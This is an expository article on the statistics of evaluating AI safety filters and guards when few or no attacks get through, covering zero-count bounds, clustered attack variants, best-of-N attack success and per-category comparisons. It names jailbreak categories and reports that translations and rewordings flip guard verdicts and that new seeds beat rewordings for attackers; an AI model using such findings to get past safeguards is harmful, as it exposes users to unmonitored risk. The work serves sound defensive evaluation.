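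The formula for zero also has a shortcut. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, traces it to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital moves 100 low-risk patients to ordinary beds without heart monitors, and none has a cardiac arrest. The rule puts the upper bound on the risk at 3/100, or 3%. Quigley and colleagues apply the rule only to samples of at least 30. The approximation is always too high, and the error grows as the sample shrinks.

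| Category | Attack prompts | False allows | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: Fictional framing | 40 | 0 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| D: False claim of authority | 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| E: Encoded text | 25 | 0 | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| F: Switch of language | 15 | 0 | 18.1% | 20.0% |
| G: Request split into pieces | 12 | 0 | 22.1% | 25.0% |
| H: Misleading formatting | 8 | 0 | 31.2% | 37.5% |

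The upper bounds for categories F, G and H are all higher than the one for role-play, where the filter missed four attacks. The company can be fairly confident that its filter lets through less than 20% of role-play attacks, but it can't yet rule out a rate of 20% for split requests or misleading formatting, even though it has never seen either succeed.

An upper bound describes how high the rate could be, but most people also want a best guess. The measured rate of zero is a poor guess, because few people would conclude from eight prompts that a filter never fails. Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n), which approximates an estimate designed to keep the largest expected error small. It gives 1.0% for category C and 5.0% for category H. They also warn against comparing bounds with estimates. In another example, a hospital had 2 serious complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate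 of 0.4%, then changed its procedure and had none in the next 125. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% for the new procedure, which makes it look six times worse if compared with the old rate. Their estimate is 0.32%, slightly better than before.

Quigley and colleagues conclude from the lower estimate that the new procedure reduced the risk. This conclusion is too strong, because even if the risk had stayed at 0.4%, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no complications in 125 insertions. The same mistake is easy to make when a new version of a filter misses no attacks in a small test.

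### Different upper limits for 0 of 8

Someone who enters 0 of 8 into statistical software will often get 36.9% instead of 31.2%. Other methods give other answers.

| Method | Upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 36.9% | 31.2% |
| Wilson | 32.4% | 25.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 33.6% | 28.3% |

The two exact upper limits, 31.2% and 36.9%, differ only in the chance they allow of the limit being too low. The one-sided limit allows 5%. The two-sided limit allows 2.5%, so at a count of zero it is 1 − 0.025^(1/n) (Thulin, 2013, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*). The other 2.5% is reserved for the chance that the lower limit is too high, which can't happen when the count is zero because the lower limit is also zero. The 36.9% is therefore a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence.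 A tester whose software offers only two-sided intervals can get the 31.2% limit by asking for a 90% interval and using its upper limit.

The Wilson interval uses a bell curve, like the normal interval, but avoids the collapse at zero. For each candidate rate p, it asks whether the measured rate is surprisingly far from p, given how much results would vary if p were the true rate. With no false allows, the upper limit is the rate that satisfies p = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which simplifies to:

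p = z² ÷ (n + z²)

For a two-sided 95% interval, z is 1.96 and the Wilson upper limit when all eight attacks are blocked is 3.84 ÷ 11.84, or 32.4%. For a one-sided bound, z is 1.645 and the limit is 25.3%, which is too low. A filter with a true rate of 25.3% has a 9.7% chance of blocking all eight attacks, almost twice the 5% that a 95% bound should allow. The error arises because the Wilson method uses a symmetric bell curve to approximate the distribution of counts, which is lopsided near zero. More data reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With 40 prompts, the one-sided Wilson bound is 6.3%, compared with an exact bound of 7.2%, and the chance of error is 7.3%. Even in very large samples, that chance stays near 6.7%.

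For a one-sided claim, the upper limit of the two-sided Wilson interval is safer than the one-sided Wilson limit, because its larger z more than makes up for the error in the normal approximation. When none of seven or more attack prompts gets through, it is always above the exact one-sided bound.

The Bayesian figures use a uniform prior, which treats every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible before the test. After n clean results, the Bayesian formula is the same as the exact one with n + 1 in place of n. For the eight clean prompts in category H, it therefore gives the limit that the exact method would give for nine.

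### Average coverage and guaranteed coverage

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior over the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The normal and bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely, especially in small samples. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size. The Clopper-Pearson interval contained the true rate more often than required, so it was wider than necessary.

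This is good advice for a typical benchmark, but the simulations are less informative about filters. They average over all true rates, and only about one in twenty of the rates drawn would be below 5%, the range a filter's developer hopes for. Some further simulations used fixed success rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, the last equivalent to a failure rate of 5%, but none used a fixed failure rate of 1% or less. The main simulation also favours the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees that its intervals have the right coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples.

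Arawjo's simulations are closer to a filter's situation because they include rates of 2% and 5%, and Arawjo reports the worst coverage as well as the average. Wilson's coverage averaged 95.3%, with a worst case of 90.8%. The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method whose prior gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, averaged 95.6% and fell to 89.0%. Clopper-Pearson averaged 97.6% and never fell below 95.0%. Arawjo also recommends Wilson, which gave narrower intervals overall with only a modest loss of coverage.

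Other papers disagree about whether the Wilson interval is reliable near zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing AI agents that operate computers, recommends it even when an agent has failed every time in as few as three attempts. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) finds that the interval's coverage drops for true rates near 0% and 100%, and recommends it only when the measured rate is not too close to either.

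Much of that drop does not undermine a safety claim. With 100 prompts and a true rate of 0.17%, about 16% of samples will contain at least one false allow. One false allow in 100 gives a Wilson interval that starts at 0.18%, just above the true rate, so the interval makes the filter look worse than it is. When the count is zero, the interval starts at zero and can miss the true rate only if its upper limit is too low, which would make the filter look too good. For a safety claim, the upper limit therefore matters most.

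The exact method has the advantage of guaranteeing at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, and Thulin notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. Thulin also points out that the binomial distribution is unusual in often being an accurate description of the data rather than a convenient approximation, as it is for a filter's verdicts on independently drawn prompts. The disadvantage is that the two-sided exact interval is wider than the Wilson interval by about 1/n on average, which is 2.5 percentage points for 40 prompts and 0.4 points for 240.

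However, this extra width is an average over all the counts that a test might produce. When the count is zero, no method that guarantees 95% coverage can give a one-sided bound below the exact one, which is 31.2% for category H. If a developer used a bound of 25% instead and the true rate were 28%, the filter would still block all eight attacks 7.2% of the time, so the reported bound would be too low more often than the 5% that 95% coverage allows. Every bound below 31.2% exceeds that 5% limit for some true rate. Bowyer and colleagues' complaint that exact intervals are too wide therefore hardly applies to a one-sided bound when no attacks get through.

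If a bound is too wide, the developer has to run more tests, but if it is too low, users face a risk that nobody has told them about. The Wilson interval is a sensible default for a table of many filters with varying error rates. A claim that a filter is safe because nothing got through should use the exact one-sided bound.

### Adding what the tester already knew

None of these intervals uses knowledge from before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that leaving it out is a serious loss when the count is zero. They use beta distributions as priors. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior carries about as much information as *a* failures in *a* + *b* tests, and the tester updates it by adding new failures to *a* and new successes to *b*.

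Their main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors inject before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues instead assume a prior with a mean equal to the old risk, 0.15%, and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the new risk has a 95% chance of being below 0.11%, and the average estimate is 0.022%. When they tried priors of very different strengths with the same mean, the 95% limit never rose above 0.4%.

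Choosing a supposedly neutral prior doesn't avoid the issue. Statisticians use several, including the uniform and Jeffreys priors, which normally give similar answers but diverge when there are no failures. Winkler and colleagues tried a family of symmetric priors that includes both. For ten results with no failures, the 95% limit ranged from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior. All of these priors also put half their probability on failure rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent or of a filter that a company is about to release.

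An informative prior can bring in assumptions that the people who chose it didn't intend. The beta distribution that fits Winkler and colleagues' two statements, Beta(0.042, 27.96), puts more than half of its probability on risks below one in 100 million. Doctors who think a new agent is probably about as risky as the old one don't believe that. The limit of 0.11% is low partly because of the curve's shape, as well as the 167 patients and the old agent's record.

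A prior for a filter might come from an earlier version. Suppose the company's previous filter allowed 3 of 60 attacks that used misleading formatting, and the engineers count those results as if they came from the new one. Their prior is Beta(3, 57), with a mean of 5.0% and a 95% limit of 10.3%. After the eight clean results in category H, it becomes Beta(3, 65), with a mean of 4.4% and a limit of 9.1%. That limit is far below the exact bound of 31.2%, but almost all the improvement comes from the old filter's record. If the new version has a weakness that the old one lacked, the limit won't reflect it. A developer who uses a prior in a safety claim should also report the bound without one.

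Winkler and colleagues also show that using a cautious upper bound in a later calculation can make a danger look smaller than it is. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the test's false-positive rate. At that rate, the chance that Casey had the disorder is 1.8%. With a more realistic estimate of the rate, based on expert knowledge of the test, the chance is 5.3%.

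The same reversal can happen with filters. An upper bound of 31.2% is cautious when a company is deciding whether to release a filter. But if the company is deciding whether to replace a filter it already uses, a high figure for the current filter makes the replacement look better by comparison. Winkler and colleagues recommend reporting the whole range of plausible rates with their probabilities, so that people using the result can choose the summary that suits their decision.

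### How far a clean result should move belief

The exact bound gives the true rates compatible with a clean result. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) instead starts with a true rate p and calculates how often a test of n attacks would fail to reveal it. This probability is (1 − p)^n, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. The paper is about attacks on language models themselves, but the arithmetic is the same for filters.

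The table below gives this probability for categories H and C of the example and for a test of 520 attacks, the number in the public collection AdvBench.

| True false-allow rate | Clean result on 8 attacks | Clean result on 40 attacks | Clean result on 520 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.0% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 66.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

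A filter that lets through one attack in a hundred will almost certainly let through at least one in a test of 520 independent attacks. A filter that lets through one in a thousand will more likely than not block all 520, but someone who can send thousands of attacks will probably get several past it.

The 59.4% is the chance that a filter with a 0.1% rate gets a clean result. It is not the chance that a filter with a clean result has a 0.1% rate, which also depends on how plausible that rate was beforehand. Kaur handles this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the clean result is under two hypotheses. If the worse hypothesis is a rate of p₁ and the better one is a rate of p₀, then:

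likelihood ratio = ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))^n

Multiplying the odds of the worse hypothesis before the test by this ratio gives its odds after the test. A ratio near 1 means the test barely changed the odds, and a ratio near 0 means it greatly reduced them.

Suppose the company thinks a category's true rate is equally likely to be 5% or 2.5%. In category H, eight clean results are 0.81 times as likely at a 5% rate as at 2.5%, so they lower the probability of the 5% rate from 50% to 45%, which should hardly affect anyone's opinion. In category C, the same ratio for 40 clean results is 0.35, which lowers the probability to 26%, a useful change.

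Kaur's calculations for 520 tests also compare each rate with one half as large. A clean result is 0.073 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.5%, so it lowers a 50% belief in the higher rate to 7%. For 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and belief falls only to 44%. For 0.01% and 0.005%, it falls to 49%. Clean results are therefore strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur uses this to reject both the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless and the habit of treating a perfect score as proof of safety.

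Comparing each rate with half of itself makes the evidence look weaker than some other comparisons would. But the ratio can't fall below the false-certification probability, which is its value when the alternative is a perfect filter. For a rate of 0.1% and 520 tests, that is 0.594. Someone who initially thought the filter was equally likely to be perfect or to let through 0.1% of attacks should still give the second possibility a 37% chance after a perfect score.

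Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 tests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77, which is a smaller change. When the higher rate is above about 0.13% and the lower rate is half of it, the clean result is the stronger evidence. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, a tester would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one, so even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate.

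The maximum acceptable ratio depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of 0.01 or less before release. A perfect score on 520 attacks doesn't meet that standard even for a failure rate of 1%.

Better attacks can provide stronger evidence than a longer list of ordinary ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers for a skilled team that would break a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the likelihood ratio for weak versus strong is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence against a rate of 0.1%. The whole campaign counts as one test, however many prompts the team sends, because each prompt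 builds on the last. The failure is evidence of a strong system only if the team breaks strong systems less often than weak ones, so a failure by a team that breaks both 90% of the time would not count.

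## Variants of one seed are not separate tests

The bounds in the previous section assume that every prompt is an independent test, but variants of one seed are not independent. Suppose the 40 fictional-framing prompts in category C are 8 seeds in 5 wordings each. The filter still blocked all 40, but the upper bound of 7.2% holds only if two wordings of one seed are no more likely to get the same verdict than two unrelated prompts. If all five wordings of a seed always get the same verdict, the company has tested only 8 attacks and the upper bound is 31.2%, as in category H.

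### Why variants pass or fail together

Wordings of one seed share a goal, a storyline and often much of their vocabulary. A filter trained to recognise the storyline will probably block all of them, and a filter trained on nothing similar may allow all of them. Repeated runs of one wording are even more alike. Most filters barely vary from run to run, so a second run adds almost no information.

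Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured this kind of agreement for 19 guards, which check an AI agent's actions one step at a time. They changed the user's request, kept the agent's action and history identical, and counted how many of the 1,220 verdicts changed. English rewordings changed at most 7.1% of any guard's verdicts, apart from one noisy guard that changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spacing differed. Translations into five languages changed at most 12.1%. A prompt filter would probably be less consistent, because its whole input changes. When translation did change verdicts, they often changed together. One guard blocked 12% of the 26 steps that followed an English request for a hotel, and 92% of the same steps when the request was in Turkish.

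*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested guards on paraphrases of models' whole answers rather than on prompts. When a guard scored an answer as clearly safe, at least one paraphrase got the opposite verdict less than 1% of the time. For answers scored as clearly unsafe, the figure was between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard. Variants of unsafe text therefore do not always share a verdict, although individual paraphrases agree more often than these figures might suggest, since one changed verdict is enough to count the whole set as changed.

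Raw agreement between variants exaggerates their dependence when most verdicts are the same. If a filter allows 5% of attacks and its verdicts on variants are independent, two variants will get the same verdict 90.5% of the time by chance.

### Effective sample size

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures the dependence that remains after allowing for chance. Here a cluster is a seed with all its variants. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, defines ρ as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters:

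ρ = variance between seeds ÷ (variance between seeds + variance within seeds)

When ρ, the correlation between the filter's verdicts on variants of one seed, is 0, those verdicts agree no more often than verdicts on unrelated prompts, and when ρ is 1, they always agree. If the false-allow rate is p, the verdicts on two variants differ with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). At a 5% false-allow rate, that probability is 9.5% for ρ = 0 and 6.7% for ρ = 0.3, so a small change in raw agreement can reflect a large change in ρ.

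Clustering makes the measured rate less precise. The design effect is the factor by which it raises the variance of that rate, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size. With n prompts and m variants per seed:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For category C, n is 40 and m is 5. The last column below gives the result of the exact formula for a zero, using the effective sample size.

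| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound after a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 | 7.2% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 18.2 | 15.2% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 8 | 31.2% |

A ρ of 0.3 is plausible for language-model tests in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a benchmark of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of each problem as a cluster made the standard error 1.88 times as large. That implies a design effect of 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 questions carried as much information as about 700 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Neither study tested a filter, and ρ for a filter could be quite different.

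Large clusters can greatly reduce the effective sample size even when ρ is small. In one of Kaur's examples, 25 variants per seed and a ρ of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 prompts would provide as much information as 294 independent ones. If the company wrote 100 wordings of each of its 8 seeds and ρ were 0.3, its 800 prompts would be equivalent to about 26 independent ones. Running the same prompts again can help even less. Miller shows that repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck of which questions the tester chose. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, repetition adds no information.

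Each cluster also has to be wide enough to include all the related items. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and every answer to them, because treating the answers as independent would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Demirkiran and Ernstberger grouped their steps into 589 records of agents at work, but those records came from only 58 user requests. They acknowledge that this probably makes their intervals too narrow.

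### The bound when every variant is blocked

The 15.2% in the table is an approximation, because the design effect describes how much a measured rate varies, while the bound after a clean result depends on the probability of seeing no false allows. Kaur calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model instead.

In that model, each seed has its own false-allow rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and its variants get through independently at that rate. The average rate p is α ÷ (α + β), and ρ is 1 ÷ (α + β + 1). The probability that the filter blocks all m variants of a seed is:

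β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)

Each factor is the chance that the filter blocks the next variant, given that it blocked all the earlier ones. The factors rise towards 1 because each block makes it more likely that the filter handles this seed well.

Category C has eight seeds, so to get its bound, the tester raises this product to the eighth power and finds the p at which the result is 5%. With ρ at 0.3, the bound is 11.8%, so the heuristic was too pessimistic in this case. The bound also depends on the shape of the distribution. If the filter always blocks 66% of seeds and lets through each wording of the others 39% of the time, ρ is still 0.3, but the bound is 13.4%.

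A larger problem is that we can't estimate ρ from category C. The filter blocked all five variants of every seed, so the variance is zero both between and within seeds, and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. This result could come from a filter that treats variants independently or from one that always treats them alike.

Resampling does not solve the problem either. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a study of language models as a defence against social engineering, computes its intervals by resampling whole scenario families with all their variants. With eight clean seeds, the resulting interval is still 0% to 0%, as it is with the ordinary bootstrap. Anglin proposes adding one artificial cluster with one success and one failure before resampling. For category C, this raises the upper limit of the 95% interval to 8.3%, which is still below the 8.8% that the exact two-sided method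 gives for 40 independent prompts, so the correction is too small here.

Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model with priors on the average rate and the strength of the clustering, ρ. In their simulations of small clustered benchmarks, it was the only method tested whose intervals kept the right coverage. But when no attacks get through, the bound depends heavily on the prior for ρ. Their prior puts half its weight on values above 0.59, which is cautious but may not suit a particular filter.

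The company could use a value of ρ from role-play, where some attacks got through, if it says so and the two categories have similar kinds of variants. If it has no suitable value, it can compute the bound from the number of seeds instead. The share of prompts that get through cannot exceed the share of seeds with at least one wording that gets through. None of the 8 seeds had one, so 31.2% is a valid upper bound whatever ρ is, as long as the seeds are independent.

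### A study with 45 probes

*Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (Maiorano, 2026) shows how much the two ways of counting can differ. The study switched off a system's pattern filter and measured how often the system still blocked an attack, mostly because the model refused. Its figures are block rates for a whole system rather than false-allow rates for a filter, but the same statistics apply.

The corpus had 45 base prompts, or probes, in five categories. Running each probe and its paraphrases five times produced 1,430 results. An automatic scorer searched each answer for preset refusal phrases and recorded no blocks in any category. The reported upper limits on the block rate were all below 5%, and Maiorano concludes from the data that the model's safety training contributed no more than five percentage points.

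The smallest category had only three probes. Its reported upper limit of 4% matches the Wilson limit for 90 results, which is three probes in six wordings, each run five times. If results from the same probe always agreed, the effective sample size would be three and the exact upper bound would be 63%. In the largest category, with 27 probes, the reported limit rounds to 0%, but zero blocks in 27 independent probes would give an upper bound of 10.5%. The right figures probably lie between these extremes, because the model's answers had some randomness, but we can't tell where from zeros alone. The data therefore rule out a contribution above five points only if results from the same probe were close to independent.

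Block rates were very different in a second part of the study, where a language model judged whether the system had refused. Across 125 results on other variants, they ranged from 56% to 100% in the same five categories. The gap could come from the change of scorer or the change of prompts. Maiorano's explanation is that the phrase scorer missed refusals in unusual wording, which may well be true, but the second set of prompts also came from only 25 of the probes and a different rewriting process. Running both scorers on the same answers would separate the two effects, but the study does not report how well the scorers agree. The judge was also the same model as the one under test, and Maiorano warns that it may have been biased towards its own answers.

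Clustering affects the high rates too. The smallest category's 100% block rate has a Wilson interval of 57% to 100%, based on five blocks in five results. At five runs per probe, all five results come from a single probe.

### Prompts and responses have different rates

Repeated runs can also make it unclear what a percentage measures. Kaur discusses an example from the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and reported four cases in which its response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

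However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, anywhere from 4 to 20 responses could have been harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The model card does not give the number, but it does report that about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were affected, so responses to the same prompt were neither independent nor identical.

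Kaur argues that the rate per response matters more for deployment because users receive responses. That is true for someone who asks once, but the rate per prompt is closer to what matters for someone who asks five times and needs only one harmful response.

### Many attempts

If each attempt independently gets through with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts gets through is:

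1 − (1 − p)^K

Even when a test finds no false allows in a category, the chance that at least one of several attacks gets through can be higher than the upper bound on the false-allow rate. After 40 independent prompts with no false allows, the rate could still be 7.2%, and at that rate there is a 53% chance that at least one of ten new attacks gets through.

The formula applies to an attacker who starts from a new seed each time. Someone who sends the same prompt to a filter with fixed verdicts gains nothing by repeating it. Rewording one seed can help, but less than trying new seeds, because some seeds have a much higher chance of getting through than others. The beta-binomial model covers this case, where m is now the number of attempts. The table below compares an attacker who uses new seeds with one who rewords a single seed, using an average rate of 1% for both and a ρ of 0.3 for the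 rewording attacker.

| Attempts | New seed each time | Rewordings of one seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 13.7% |

The second column grows slowly because most seeds in this population have a rate very close to zero. An attacker who starts with one of them will probably fail a thousand times, but can do much better by switching to another seed.

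Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same model to predict how often attacks on language models succeed after many attempts. They call their method SABER. Each harmful request has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and for a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that have never succeeded is roughly:

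constant × N^(−α)

A larger α makes that share fall faster. This follows from the paper's formulas, although the text states the opposite at one point. In the table's second column, α is about 0.023, so doubling the number of attempts removes only about 1.6% of the remaining failures. Attack methods can differ in α, so the one that does better on the first attempt may not stay ahead. In one comparison, Feng and colleagues found that the method with the lower success rate on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

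SABER was tested on 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. It used 100 attempts at each request to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. A simpler method puts each request's measured success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is 1,000, and averages the results. The simpler method's predictions were off by 12.0 percentage points on average, and SABER's were off by 1.7. In one combination, the actual share was 92.6%, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and SABER 89.4%.

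The simpler method goes wrong because it treats a measured zero as a true zero. If a request never succeeded in 100 attempts, the method predicts that it will never succeed in 1,000. SABER avoids this by using the requests that sometimes succeeded to estimate how many of the others have a low but nonzero success rate. This only works if there are some successes. If every attempt at every request had failed, the best-fitting success rate would be zero, and SABER would also predict no successes in 1,000 attempts.

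## Why small categories produce zeros

In the example, the six categories with no false allows are also the six smallest. We would expect something like this even if the filter blocked every technique equally well, because a test of 8 prompts gives it far fewer chances to miss an attack than a test of 60.

### Zeros expected by chance

Suppose all eight categories have an underlying false-allow rate of 2.5%, the rate measured for the whole corpus. The probability of seeing no false allows in a category with n independent prompts is then 0.975^n.

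| Category | Attack prompts | Chance of a zero if the rate is 2.5% | False allows in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Role-play | 60 | 22% | 4 |
| B: Instruction override | 50 | 28% | 2 |
| C: Fictional framing | 40 | 36% | 0 |
| D: False claim of authority | 30 | 47% | 0 |
| E: Encoded text | 25 | 53% | 0 |
| F: Switch of language | 15 | 68% | 0 |
| G: Request split into pieces | 12 | 74% | 0 |
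| H: Misleading formatting | 8 | 82% | 0 |

The chances add up to 4.1, so the company should expect about four zeros, but it got six. If every category had the same rate of 2.5%, about 14% of tests would produce six or more zeros, so the number of zeros is weak evidence that those six categories are safer than the other two.

The location of the misses is better evidence. If six misses fell at random among the 240 prompts, they would all land in one or two categories only 2.4% of the time. (The 14% is higher because it includes tests with only two or three misses, which leave most categories at zero wherever they land.) So the company has some reason to think its categories don't all have the same miss rate. It still knows very little about any one small category, since six random misses would leave category H at zero 81% of the time.

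Even the 2.4% assumes that the misses are independent. If the four role-play misses are wordings of one seed and the two instruction-override misses are wordings of another, the filter made only two separate mistakes. Two mistakes can affect at most two categories, so six zeros would be guaranteed.

A developer can also create zeros by dividing the same corpus more finely. Six false allows can appear in at most six categories, so if the company sorted its 240 prompts into 24 categories of ten, at least 18 categories would have zero false allows, even though the filter had not changed.

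The law section of POLY-GUARD, the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, has 2,000 single requests covering 200 rules, or ten per rule, about half of them safe by design. A filter that allowed 10% of the unsafe requests under every rule would have a 59% chance of blocking all five for a given rule. On average, it would let no unsafe requests through for about 118 of the 200 rules. Kang and colleagues report results for broader risk categories, which reduces the problem.

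Dividing a corpus can still be useful, because a single rate for 240 prompts could easily hide a weakness to misleading formatting. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that small groups may bear harms that random evaluation rarely detects. But small groups also produce spurious differences. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, notes that separate estimates for small or noisy groups can exaggerate the differences between them.

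### Bounds that hold at the same time

The exact upper bound for a single category has at most a 5% chance of being too low, but the chance that at least one of the eight bounds in a table is too low can be higher. If the errors were independent and each bound had the full 5% chance, at least one would be too low in 34% of tests. That is a worst case. For example, the bound for category H is always at least 31.2%, so it can be too low only if the true rate is higher than that.

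The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% among the categories. With eight categories, each bound may have only a 0.625% chance of error, and the formula for a zero becomes:

upper bound = 1 − (0.05 ÷ 8)^(1/n)

| Category | False allows | Bound for this category alone | Bound that holds jointly with the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 60 | 14.6% | 19.1% |
| B | 2 of 50 | 12.1% | 16.8% |
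| C | 0 of 40 | 7.2% | 11.9% |
| D | 0 of 30 | 9.5% | 15.6% |
| E | 0 of 25 | 11.3% | 18.4% |
| F | 0 of 15 | 18.1% | 28.7% |
| G | 0 of 12 | 22.1% | 34.5% |
| H | 0 of 8 | 31.2% | 47.0% |

The company needs the corrected bounds in the last column if it publishes a separate bound for every category and wants readers to rely on all eight at once. It also needs them if it chooses which bound to report after seeing the results, for example by advertising the 7.2% for fictional framing because it is the lowest in the table. It doesn't need them for a category that it named before the test, or for the rate over the whole corpus.

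A single ceiling for all the categories doesn't need the correction either. The company can say with 95% confidence that every category has a rate of at most 31.2%, the highest of the eight uncorrected bounds. That statement can be false only if the bound for the category with the highest true rate is too low, and the chance of that is at most 5%, whichever category it is. The company needs the corrected bound of 47.0% only if it states a separate bound for each category and wants 95% confidence that all eight hold.

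### What happens on a retest

Suppose the company tests the six clean categories again, with 130 new prompts in the same proportions. If every category has a true rate of 2.5%, it should expect about three false allows and has a 96% chance of at least one. The filter will then seem to have become worse at the techniques it handled best. If the company also repeats the test on the other two categories, it should expect 2.75 false allows there, down from six in the first test.

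A category that scores zero on one test tends to score higher on the next, an effect called regression to the mean. The zero may come from a low true miss rate, good luck or both, and the luck doesn't carry over to new prompts. The measured rate can't fall below zero, so it can only stay the same or rise. The effect is smaller if the categories' true rates really differ, because those rates then explain more of the low score. Regression to the mean can also make retraining look effective when it isn't. If a developer retrains the filter on role-play attacks because it missed unusually many of them on the first test, the developer should expect fewer role-play misses on the second even if the retraining did nothing.

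POLY-GUARD comes close to retesting a zero, because it has related categories for several platforms. WildGuard, a filter from the research institute AllenAI, blocked every unsafe example in the intellectual-property category based on Reddit's rules. The scores Kang and colleagues report for that category are all multiples of 1/60, so it probably had 60 unsafe examples. With 60 independent examples, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 4.9%. In the closest categories for other platforms, WildGuard missed 3.3% of the unsafe examples for Spotify, 4.4% for Discord, 21.0% for X and 23.2% for Instagram.

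Each platform has its own rules, so some of these differences probably reflect different material rather than luck. The Reddit category also comes from a single rule, so its examples may be too similar to count as 60 independent tests. Either way, it would have been wrong to conclude from the Reddit result that WildGuard catches intellectual-property violations.

Tests of coding agents provide a looser comparison. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, estimate an agent's score on a software benchmark from a small share of its tasks and the records of earlier agents. On four benchmarks, they found that new agents solved between 0.7% and 2.1% of the tasks that no earlier agent had solved. Here a zero means no successes rather than no misses, and the retest uses new agents on the same tasks.

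The zeros in those records did not mean that the success rate was exactly zero, but they did indicate that it was low on average. On the largest benchmark, new agents solved 1.8% of the tasks that all 10 or 11 earlier agents had failed. That average is much closer to zero than to 26%, the exact upper bound on the success rate for one task after ten failures.

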